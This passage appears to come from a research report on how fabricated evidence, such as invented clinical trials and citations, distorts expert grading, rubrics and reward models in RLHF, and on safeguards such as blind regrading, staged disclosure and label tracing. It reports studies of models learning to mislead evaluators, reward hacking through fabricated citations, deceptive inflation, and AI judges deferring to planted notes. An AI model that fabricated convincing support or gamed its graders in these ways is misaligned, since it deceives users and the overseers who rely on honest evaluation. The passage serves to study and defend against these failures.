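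Wu's swaps were artificial, however. No annotator had come to believe anything false, and in the main experiment the wrong labels followed no common pattern. Developers typically use reward models several times larger than either of Wu's, and the larger of the two tolerated twice as many bad labels. But Wu estimates that 10% to 15% of the dataset's labels were already noise, which would put the total share of bad labels above the swap rates.

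In at least one real case, a systematic error went unnoticed for months after a dataset's release. Wu points out that a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, affected which response counted as better in nearly half of the examples. People found the bug only by inspecting the data by hand.

### What different fabrications have in common

Contaminated labels are probably a far smaller share of most datasets than the 16% to 33% in Wu's experiments, but they could still be a large share of the labels on a particular question. If the physician graded 27 pairs where the better answer depended on whether these two drugs interact, her labels would make up less than 0.1% of a dataset of 40,000 comparisons, but perhaps all of its labels on that question. Nobody seems to have tested whether a reward model would learn a medical claim from 27 labels.

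If a hundred experts each accept a different invented trial, their false beliefs concern different drugs and may not show up in the scores. But they have all rewarded a report for citing a trial in confident detail, and a reward model can learn to favor that feature from the text alone, without learning anything about the drugs. Wu's experiments give some reason to expect this. The smaller reward model tended to score longer answers higher even after training on labels that contained no information because half had been swapped.

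*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) tested a crude scorer that looked only at an answer's citations. It checked how many there were, whether they had the usual format, and whether the author and journal names looked plausible, but not whether the cited works existed. It scored answers from a fully trained model higher than those from its untrained version in 86% of 3,600 pairs. Among pairs with equal numbers of citations, the figure was 52%, close to chance, so the scorer was rewarding the number of citations, not convincing detail.

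The scorer learned from models' outputs rather than experts' choices, so the result shows what a carelessly built proxy would reward, not what physicians reward. The votes Miroyan and colleagues analysed are more direct evidence about people. Answers with more citations also tended to win those votes, even when the citations were irrelevant.

### One false line in a rubric

A preference label compares one pair of outputs and affects the scores of others only through what the reward model learns from it, whereas a rubric applies directly to every answer to its question. Suppose the physician writes ten equally weighted criteria for a question about the two drugs, and one criterion wrongly requires a warning about the interaction. If the model in training answers that question 16 times in each of ten rounds, the automated scorer will apply the false criterion 160 times. Unless somebody reviews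 the rubric, no second physician's opinion will reduce the error's effect.

The false criterion may also become more influential as training goes on. Some training methods compare several answers to the same question and reinforce the ones that score best. At first the answers differ on all ten criteria, and the false one is a small part of the total. Once the model reliably meets the nine sound criteria, only the false warning still separates high scores from low ones.

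A written correction can spread an error even more directly. In the clinical-note project described earlier, physicians could edit the notes they preferred. If a physician adds a sentence about the interaction and developers train a model to reproduce her edited text, the model learns to imitate the false claim itself rather than inferring her preferences from her choices.

Some rubric-based systems also check sources. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) includes a separate citation reward, in which a language model compares each cited claim with the retrieved source text and gives 1 for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none. An invented trial should score 0 because no retrieved text would support it. But the citation reward checks the claims in the answer, not those in the rubric. If a rubric requires a warning that no source supports, a model that gives the warning gets rubric points but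 no citation credit, and the result depends on which reward counts for more. No known study has planted a false criterion in an expert's rubric and measured what the trained model learned.

### Training that rewards convincing fabrications

If experts accept some fabrications and reject others, training favours the ones they accept. Suppose half of a model's fabrications are clumsy and half are convincing. Experts who catch 90% of the clumsy ones and 30% of the convincing ones catch 60% overall. If training then eliminates the clumsy ones, the experts will catch only 30%, although they are as careful as before. Developers collect the next round of labels on the new model's outputs, where a larger share of the fabrications are convincing, and the cycle repeats.

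In the best-known experiment on this loop, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. They then paid people to judge the answers, allowing three minutes for a question and ten for a program. Training made evaluators more likely to approve the answers but barely made the answers more correct. The table shows how often evaluators approved wrong answers.

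| Task and reward used in training | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Story questions, reward model for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models fabricated evidence before and after training, but evaluators found the later fabrications more convincing. In one case, the trained model supported a wrong answer about open-access journals with made-up economic statistics, and the evaluator cited the statistics as a reason to agree.

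Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* that flaws in the set-up probably produced much of this effect. The model saw too little of each story to work out the answers to about 87% of the questions. The reward model saw none of the story, so it could reward an argument only for sounding right. When they supplied the full stories, used a newer model and made some smaller changes, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and the reward no longer rose at the expense of correctness.

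Chandna and colleagues re-ran only the version with the general reward model and did not repeat the study with human evaluators. When they cut the stories again but used the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance and did not fall as the reward rose. The original result therefore seems to depend on details of the set-up and is weak evidence about ordinary training. It may still be relevant to fabricated support, because a reward model that was not given the story is in much the same position as one that cannot look up a trial. One of the original paper's authors told Chandna and colleagues that the limited information was deliberate, although the paper does not mention it.

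Later work supports parts of the loop. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), training on human feedback raised the share of responses with a perfect satisfaction rating to more than 80%. On a marketplace benchmark, it also increased unverified claims and paltering, which means misleading someone with true statements. The loop would produce satisfied evaluators, but the result doesn't show that their mistaken beliefs caused the change.

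In the most relevant recent test, Naboulsi followed three families of open models through each stage of training and asked them 900 questions about law, science and medicine. Asking for at least two citations raised the share of trained models' answers with a fabricated citation from 34% to 74%. Asking for a longer answer without mentioning citations had a much smaller effect.

Fabricated citations became more likely before any preference labels were used, which weakens the case that the labels cause the increase. After the first stage of further training, in which models imitate example answers and no preference labels or reward model are used, the odds of a fabricated citation were about 10 times as high as in models that had only learned to predict text. After the next stage, which did use preference labels, the odds were 17 times as high as in the text-prediction models, but the confidence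 intervals for the two figures overlap. Models also gave 50% to 75% more citations per answer after the preference stage, so preference labels may have added to the problem by encouraging models to cite more.

Naboulsi concludes that fabricated citations may result from what training rewards, but that the evidence doesn't prove it. The models may instead be responding to requests for sources they cannot supply. Distinguishing these explanations would require training otherwise identical models with different rewards. Naboulsi tested older open models, so the fabrication rates may not apply to the newest systems.

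### Graders who see only part of the evidence

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies a similar problem mathematically. In its model, evaluators see only part of what an AI system did, form a belief about the rest, and tend to choose whatever looks better given that belief. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, training on such choices is guaranteed to produce deceptive inflation, overjustification, or both. A system shows deceptive inflation when it makes its performance look better than it is, and overjustification when it goes out of its way to make a good impression.

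A physician who grades a report without looking up its sources reads the description of a trial without knowing whether the trial took place. An invented trial therefore makes the report look better than it is. A report with eight real but unnecessary citations might be an example of overjustification, since the system's effort would go toward impressing her instead of informing her.

Lang and colleagues also asked whether developers could correct for this if they knew exactly what evaluators had seen. Sometimes developers could recover what the evaluators valued. In other realistic cases, different values would have produced the same choices, so no amount of feedback could show which values the evaluators held. If a report with a real trial and one with an invented trial look identical to every grader, a reward model cannot learn from their labels to prefer the real one.

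The evaluator's standards can also change. Micah Carroll and colleagues (2024) formally study people whose preferences the AI can influence. Report A has a similar effect when its false claim changes the physician's standard, so that she marks down report B and later outputs that repeat the claim meet her standard. The system would not have to plan this. Developers usually score each output separately, so report A's score doesn't include its effect on later grades, but the changed grades still enter the data.

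### Checkable answers and careful experts

One reply is that developers increasingly use rewards that do not depend on anyone's opinion. A program can check a mathematical proof or run software, so an expert's false belief cannot affect the reward. Wen and colleagues found that models trained on true correctness misled evaluators far less often than models trained on the flawed rewards, and their answers became more accurate.

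Rewards based on automatic checks can prevent only the errors that the checks cover. In two of Naboulsi's three model families, the final stage of training rewarded answers that a program could verify, and the odds of a fabricated citation were the same after it as before. If the reward depends only on the final answer, a model is not penalized for supporting a correct answer with an invented study. The check may also be too weak. In Wen and colleagues' programming task, the reward required a program to pass only the two simplest tests, and some incorrect programs then passed every test that the evaluators wrote.

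Checking whether a citation exists is also prone to error. When Naboulsi looked up 50 citations automatically in scholarly and legal databases, the results matched a human check only 46% of the time. Adding a language model that could search the web raised this to 96%, but on a second, harder sample the combined system caught just 78% of the fabrications. No such check exists for many expert judgments, such as whether a research proposal is worth pursuing, so Baig and colleagues had to treat researchers' preferences as the correct answers.

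Careful experts are the other remedy, but their labels help only a little while fabrications are rare. Suppose reports that cite a real trial are one unit better than reports that cite nothing, and reports that cite an invented trial are one unit worse. In the training data, 95% of the cited trials are real. The experts catch every fake, but the reward model cannot distinguish real trials from fake ones from the text. Reports that cite a trial win 70.8% of their comparisons with reports that don't, so the reward model gives them all a bonus of 0.89, including those that cite fakes. If the experts had believed every fake, the bonus would have been 1.00.

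The experts' care matters much more in later rounds. A bonus for citing trials encourages a model to invent one whenever it cannot find a real one. Suppose half of the trials in the next batch of reports are fake. The bonus would stay at 1.00 if the experts believed the fakes, but it would fall to zero if they caught them all, and training would then stop encouraging such citations. This correction requires developers to keep collecting labels on the newest model's outputs and experts to keep catching fabrications that training may have made more convincing.

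## Ways to protect expert judgments and how well they work

Experts can keep catching fabrications only if earlier ones have not distorted their judgment. Grading projects can try to protect that judgment before an expert reads an output, while she grades it, and after somebody exposes a fabrication. Most available measures have a drawback, because making an expert more resistant to false information can also make her more resistant to correct information.

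### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

One precaution is to have experts commit to an answer before they see the AI's. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* with 150 members of the public in Spain, who judged three criminal cases from witness testimony. A supposed AI system rated each defendant's probability of guilt as high or low. Its rating agreed with the testimony in the first two cases and contradicted it in the third. About half of the participants gave their own rating (high, medium or low) before they saw the AI's, and the rest gave theirs afterwards.

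In the third case, where the rating was wrong, 66.2% of those who judged before seeing the rating gave the verdict that the testimony supported, compared with 36.8% of those who had already seen it. But in the first two cases, where the rating was right, 35.1% of those who judged first got both cases right, compared with 63.2% of those who had seen the rating.

If the first two cases were equally hard and unrelated, those figures correspond to about 59% and 79% accuracy per case. Seeing the rating first therefore raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points when the rating was right and lowered it by about 29 when it was wrong. By these estimates, seeing the rating first improves overall accuracy if the system is right more than about 59% of the time. But a grader's job is to notice when the AI is wrong, so the loss in accuracy from wrong ratings matters more than the gain from right ones.

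The protection also faded once people saw the rating. When those who had judged first could confirm or change the wrong rating, 43.2% gave the right verdict, compared with 34.2% of those who had seen the rating from the start, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only 10 of the 74 people who had judged first adopted the wrong rating, while 32 settled on "medium", so the AI's error had mostly made them unsure. A grading project should therefore store an expert's first answer separately from her later one.

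In a second experiment, 260 people judged nine cases on a scale from 0 to 100. When the testimony pointed to innocence and the AI wrongly suggested guilt, people who judged before seeing the AI's view gave an average rating of 18.1, compared with 28.2 for those who saw it first.

A trial with doctors gives a better idea of the drawbacks of answering before consulting AI. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) asked 70 American physicians to diagnose written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Physicians who could consult it from the start scored 85%, and those who answered alone first scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. However, those who could consult it from the start did 8.9% better on the final diagnosis and next steps. Among physicians who followed the instructions, answering first also took 92 seconds longer per case. At that rate,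 grading 2,700 responses would take an extra 69 hours.

Everett and colleagues planted no errors in the AI's advice, and GPT-4 alone scored 87%. Their trial therefore mostly measured what physicians lose by answering before they see the advice, not how well answering first protects them from bad advice.

Before reading report A, a physician can write down how likely she thinks the drugs are to interact. If she later learns that the trial was invented, she will still have her original estimate. But the note may not stop her from believing the trial in the first place. In Vicente and Matute's 2023 experiments, people who had already classified 40 images correctly on their own still followed many of the AI's wrong labels.

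### Releasing information in stages

Some forensic laboratories control the order in which examiners receive information, a method called linear sequential unmasking. A fingerprint examiner first analyses the print from the crime scene and records her conclusion and her confidence in it. She sees the suspect's print only afterwards, and the rules limit how far she may revise her first analysis. Dror reports that the FBI's laboratory moved toward a linear approach partly because of its mistaken match in the Madrid bombing case. An expanded version of the method applies to other kinds of evidence and puts the most objective and least biasing information first.

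A grading project could similarly show the physician only the question at first, then the report without its sources, and finally the sources with the results of an automated search for them. She would record a score at each stage to show how much the citations changed her judgment. The search would miss some fabrications, as Naboulsi's automated checks did, and a physician might check a citation less carefully if she knew it had passed.

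Laboratories can also withhold information irrelevant to the analysis, such as a suspect's confession. But a grader eventually needs to see a report's citations, because their quality is part of what she is grading. She can therefore delay the influence of an invented study but not avoid it altogether.

There is little evidence that staging works. According to *Bias is persistent*, a study of forensic psychological assessment, scholars recommend it despite a lack of research on its effectiveness in that field. The study's own findings are not encouraging. Laboratories have also lacked practical guidance, which CSAFE's *A Practical Tool for Information Management in Forensic Decisions* (2025) aims to provide. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, a study of face matching, describes the evidence for deciding before seeing an AI's prediction as preliminary.

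### Warnings about AI error

Warnings are easier to adopt because they don't change the order of work. Vicente and Matute (2026) tested them in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, using the task from their earlier experiments. In that task, people classify images of tissue samples with help from an AI system that always mislabels one kind of image. In the first new experiment, some participants learned that 20% of the system's recommendations were wrong, others learned that 80% were correct, and a third group learned neither. The second and third experiments used a general warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes.

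The table shows how often participants misclassified the critical images, first with the AI's labels and then after the researchers turned the system off. The figures for the second experiment are averages of its two versions.

| Experiment | Group | Errors in the first phase | Errors in the second phase, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, 175 students | No figure | 29% | 19% |
| | "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
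| | "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| Second, 198 people online | No warning | 30% | 28% |
| | Warning | 17% | 14% |
| Third, 243 people online | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| | Warning | 32% | 15% |
| | Warning, but no AI in either phase | 4% | 6% |

Warned participants made fewer errors in every comparison, but the size of the benefit is uncertain. In the first experiment, the only clear difference came in the second half of the phase with AI, between the "20% wrong" group and the group given no figure. In the third experiment, the warning made little difference while the AI was on, and warned participants made eight times as many errors as people working alone.

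Vicente and Matute conclude from the third experiment that the warning reduced the errors people carried over after the AI was turned off. Unwarned participants still made significantly more errors than people who had never used the AI, while warned participants did not. But the conclusion depends on the direct comparison between warned and unwarned participants, which was not significant. The results point in the same direction across the three experiments, which is better evidence than the third experiment alone.

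In the first two experiments, the warnings also had no detectable effect on how people classified ambiguous images with equal numbers of dark and light cells. People who had used the AI may therefore still have applied its error to new cases, even if they made fewer mistakes on familiar ones.

The experiments provide little evidence about the harm warnings can do, because the task was easy enough that participants who doubted the AI could rely on what they saw. A physician often cannot settle a question herself, so a warning may lead her to reject good sources along with bad ones. For example, if one citation in 500 were invented and a warning led her to reject 2% of the real ones because she could not find them, she would wrongly reject about ten real citations for every invented one she encountered.

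A warning that depends on the particular answer should cause fewer such mistakes. In their second trial, Qazi and colleagues gave 72 physicians six written cases, and the AI's advice contained errors in three of them. The remedy combined cues about the AI's accuracy with a traffic-light signal based on three other models. It raised physicians' scores by 7.6 percentage points. This is about half of the 14-point difference between sound and flawed advice in the first trial, but the two trials made different comparisons, so the figures do not show that the remedy recovered half of the loss. The result also does not show which of the remedy's two parts helped.

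A signal based on three models is most useful when the models make different mistakes. If each model misses 30% of invented trials independently of the others, all three will miss the same trial only about 3% of the time. But if they all tend to miss the same trials, all three will still miss 30% of them, and the physician will see a green light. Qazi and colleagues tested the signal on diagnostic advice, not on invented sources.

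### Arguments for both answers

Another approach is to show experts the case against the AI's answer. In their first study, Recchia and colleagues asked 192 people online four questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, a constructed language. Each question had two possible answers. Participants gave a first answer, questioned a language model, then answered again. They knew the model was usually right, and its answer was correct for three of each person's four questions. Half the participants also read the model's arguments for both answers before they questioned it.

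Participants who had read both arguments ended with 73% accuracy and the others with 69%, but the researchers found no significant difference in how much the two groups improved. The model alone scored 75%. On questions where the model was wrong, those who had read both arguments were more accurate. The researchers had not planned that analysis, so it is weaker evidence than their main tests.

The arguments seem to have made people more cautious in general. Someone who started at 50% would have moved to about 83% confidence in the model's answer without the arguments, and to about 74% with them. The researchers found no sign that people were more cautious when the model was wrong. Participants who read the arguments also did worse on the Brier score, which measures how far stated probabilities are from the truth. If the model had been right 95% of the time instead of 75%, the same caution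 would probably have done more harm than good.

Questioning the model sometimes helped. In 72 conversations, participants reached the right answer even though the model's original answer was wrong. In 40 of these, they noticed contradictions in the model's responses, pieced the answer together from those responses, or both. In another 20, the model switched to the right answer. Offering some participants a bonus for good questioning strategies made no significant difference to their accuracy.

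A physician could ask the system to argue that the two drugs do not interact, which might remind her of real evidence she had overlooked. But a system that fabricated a trial showing an interaction could also fabricate one showing none. She would then have two fabricated trials to check, and she might settle on an intermediate view based on both.

### Regrading by someone who never saw the fabrication

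Once a colleague exposes the invented trial, the project can ask the physician to disregard it and grade the reports again, or give the same reports to someone else. Telling people to disregard information often fails. *Bias is persistent* cites an analysis of 48 studies with 8,474 participants, in which inadmissible evidence influenced jurors' verdicts despite instructions to ignore it. Explaining to the physician how fabrications continue to influence people, or offering another explanation for what the trial had seemed to explain, would probably work better, but neither reliably removes the whole effect.

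In the earlier reward-model example, an expert who has never seen the trial wrongly prefers report A 27% of the time, while one who believes the trial prefers A 73% of the time. If a correction removes half of the trial's effect, the physician who believed the trial will rate the reports equally and choose A 50% of the time. A new grader who has never seen the trial would therefore make about half as many mistakes on this comparison as the corrected physician.

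The new grader should not know the first physician's verdict. *Cognitive biases in the peer review of bullet and cartridge case comparison* examined real casework by firearms examiners. The odds that two examiners disagreed about the strength of the evidence were about five times as high when the second did not know the first one's conclusion. For example, if informed reviewers disagreed in 5% of cases, blind reviewers would disagree in about 21%. Scientific American reports that a prominent firearms examiner testified in 2023 that in more than 50 years they had never seen a second examiner disagree with the first.

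More disagreement doesn't prove that blind reviewers are more accurate. Some of it is ordinary variation between any two experts, which informed reviewers suppress by going along with their colleague. But if a project relied on informed reviewers, the physician's error could look like a consensus.

Report B's new grader should not be told about the trial, because Connor Desai and Reimers found that correcting a false claim can introduce it to people who had never heard it. Report A's new grader will read about the trial anyway, so she needs to know that it is fake, or she may accept it too. She should not grade report B afterwards.

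A new grader also makes errors. Experts often disagree even when no evidence is fabricated, so replacing one physician's label with another's would often change the label for reasons unrelated to the trial. Several new graders would give a more reliable answer but would cost several times as much.

No known study has compared reward model labels from new graders with labels from graders who were told that evidence they had seen was fabricated. A project that discovers a fabrication could run this comparison by sending a random half of the affected outputs back to their original graders with a correction and the other half to new graders. It would also need a reference set of labels from other experts who had never seen the fabrication. Training a reward model on each version of the labels would show whether the difference mattered.

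### Tracing the affected labels

If the project has kept only the final scores, it can find report A but not the physician's later mistakes, so it won't know which other labels to regrade. The following records would let it trace those mistakes.

| Record | Use |
|---|---|
| Who opened each output, and when | Identify everyone who read the trial, and separate their earlier grades from their later ones |
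| The exact text on the screen, including colleagues' comments and automated verdicts | Find people who met the false claim without reading report A |
| Every score, choice, comment and edit, including earlier versions | Recover first judgments, and see whether a correction changed them |
| The author, date and source of each rubric criterion | Find criteria that depend on the trial |
| The labels and criteria behind each reward model | Identify the models that learned from them |

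The project would first search all outputs, comments and shared notes for the trial's title, supposed authors and main result. It would list everyone who had seen any of these details and the date each person first saw them. Then it would search the outputs those people graded after that date for any about the two drugs. This search has to be by subject, because report B never mentions the trial. A language model could do the first pass, since a claim about the interaction may use brand names or refer only to the class of drug.

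The project should search the rubrics separately. If the physician wrote a criterion that requires a warning about the interaction, the project should withdraw it and rescore every response the automated grader judged against it. The project should also check what colleagues wrote after reading her comments, because a second expert may have copied her conclusion into another rubric without knowing where it came from.

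These steps cover the false belief about the drugs. To find out whether report A also made the physician trust the system too much, the project would have to check a sample of her other grades for the same system, on any subject, from between reading the report and learning of the fabrication.

Tracing finds bad data and keeps good data from being deleted with it. Suppose the physician read report A at the start of her work and then graded 2,700 responses, 27 of them about these drugs. Deleting everything she graded would discard 2,673 other labels to remove those 27. Some of the 27 are probably right too. If each was a comparison like the one between reports A and B, she would have chosen correctly about seven times while she still believed the trial.

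Datasets that combine several experts' labels should also keep each individual label, including any that a filter rejected. In the earlier HelpSteer3 example, the filter discarded the answers of the two annotators who had looked up the trial. Keeping those answers would let a project remove the three contaminated labels and still have two good ones, whereas a project that had kept only the average would have to collect new labels.

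Because the records link individual experts to their mistakes, experts who fear blame may be less willing to admit that a fabrication fooled them. A project can replace names with codes and still do the tracing. Even so, the records won't include informal conversations between graders.

Nobody appears to have tested this kind of tracing on reward data, so it is unclear how many affected labels it would find, or whether replacing them would remove what a reward model had learned from them. If the developer has already used the reward model to train another model, correcting the labels will not change that second model until somebody retrains it.

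### Replacing the expert with an AI judge

An AI judge can look up every source without getting tired, and a project can clear its memory before each judgment so that it cannot carry a false claim from one report to the next. But projects often give AI judges notes from earlier reviewers, and the judges tend to defer to those notes.

Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, tested four AI models as judges of other AI systems' work, including software fixes and changes to databases. The judges could run code, query the database and inspect files. The researchers recorded each judge's verdict, then asked again after adding a note claiming that a domain expert had reviewed the work and confidently reached the opposite conclusion. The judges reversed up to 40% of their initially correct verdicts.

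In one case, a judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had moved correctly, then failed the work anyway because of the note. This kind of deference, in which judges stated the right answer and then overruled themselves, accounted for 67% and 75% of the harmful reversals in the two Claude models. Both models changed correct verdicts more often in runs where they took more investigative steps. Even a tentative remark from someone who admitted they had only skimmed the work led judges to reverse about one in ten correct verdicts.

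An AI judge that read the physician's comment about a documented interaction might therefore search for the trial, find nothing and still mark report B down. Brown and colleagues found that notes attributed to a domain expert had the largest effect, and that notes asserting a fault influenced the judge far more than notes asking it to check for one. If graders must pass notes to an AI judge, they should phrase them as questions.

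The researchers also tried four safeguards on one of the Claude models. The note always contradicted the judge's first verdict, so it was right whenever the judge had been wrong and could help as well as harm.

| Safeguard | Correct verdicts overturned | Wrong verdicts corrected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 30% |
| Instruction not to defer to earlier verdicts | 5% | 12% |
| Guidance based on the judge's past runs | 8% | 13% |
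| Requirement to cite evidence for each criterion | 16% | 19% |
| Second check of "fail" verdicts | 16% | 29% |

The instruction not to defer prevented the most harm but also removed more than half of the help. Based on these figures, the instruction improves overall accuracy only if the judge is right in more than about 58% of its disagreements with the note. A project whose human reviewers are usually right when they disagree with the AI would do better without it. However, only about a third of the helpful reversals came from better investigation. In many of the others, the judge had deferred to a note that happened to be right. The researchers also wrote the instruction knowing what kind of note the judge would see, so it may work less well against other influences.

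Earlier scores can affect AI judges too. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight models grade 20 texts on a scale from 0 to 5. In one condition, the prompt described the text as a revision and gave an attempt number and a random earlier score below 4. Seven of the models gave lower grades in this condition, by 0.03 to 0.71 points. The researchers changed several things in the prompt at once, so they could not attribute the whole effect to the earlier score.

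They also gave GPT-4.1 marketing messages that an older AI system had classified for compliance with messaging rules. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of the older system's wrong labels when those labels were hidden, but only 11.3% when they were shown. On messages that the older system had classified correctly, showing GPT-4.1 a wrong label reduced its accuracy from 76.3% to 68.5%.

An instruction to ignore irrelevant scores and labels worked on one task but not the other. It stopped a wrong label from reducing GPT-4.1's average accuracy on the marketing messages. But when GPT-4.1 graded a summary, the earlier score lowered its grade by 0.46 points with the instruction and 0.43 without it. Asking the model to reason step by step increased the drop to 0.63. Kapetanovic and colleagues therefore recommend leaving such information out of the prompt wherever possible, which is more reliable than asking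 the judge to ignore it.

The same applies to an expert's own answer. In Everett and colleagues' trial, GPT-4 was supposed to analyse each case independently before considering the physician's diagnoses. In a sample of cases where it had received those diagnoses, its list included all three 48% of the time. When it had not received any, its list included all three of a physician's diagnoses for the same case 3% of the time. If an AI judge is meant to be an independent check on the physician, the project should get the judge's verdict before showing it the physician's.

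Developers often replace AI judges, and all the judges in these experiments are older than the strongest models of late 2026. A newer judge may be less influenced by false notes, but its scores may not be comparable with the old ones. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) recommends first testing the new judge on a fixed set of outputs from the same field. If its scores differ from the old judge's by a constant amount, the project can adjust for the difference. If it ranks the outputs in a different order, no general conversion will recover the old scores, and the project must grade everything again.
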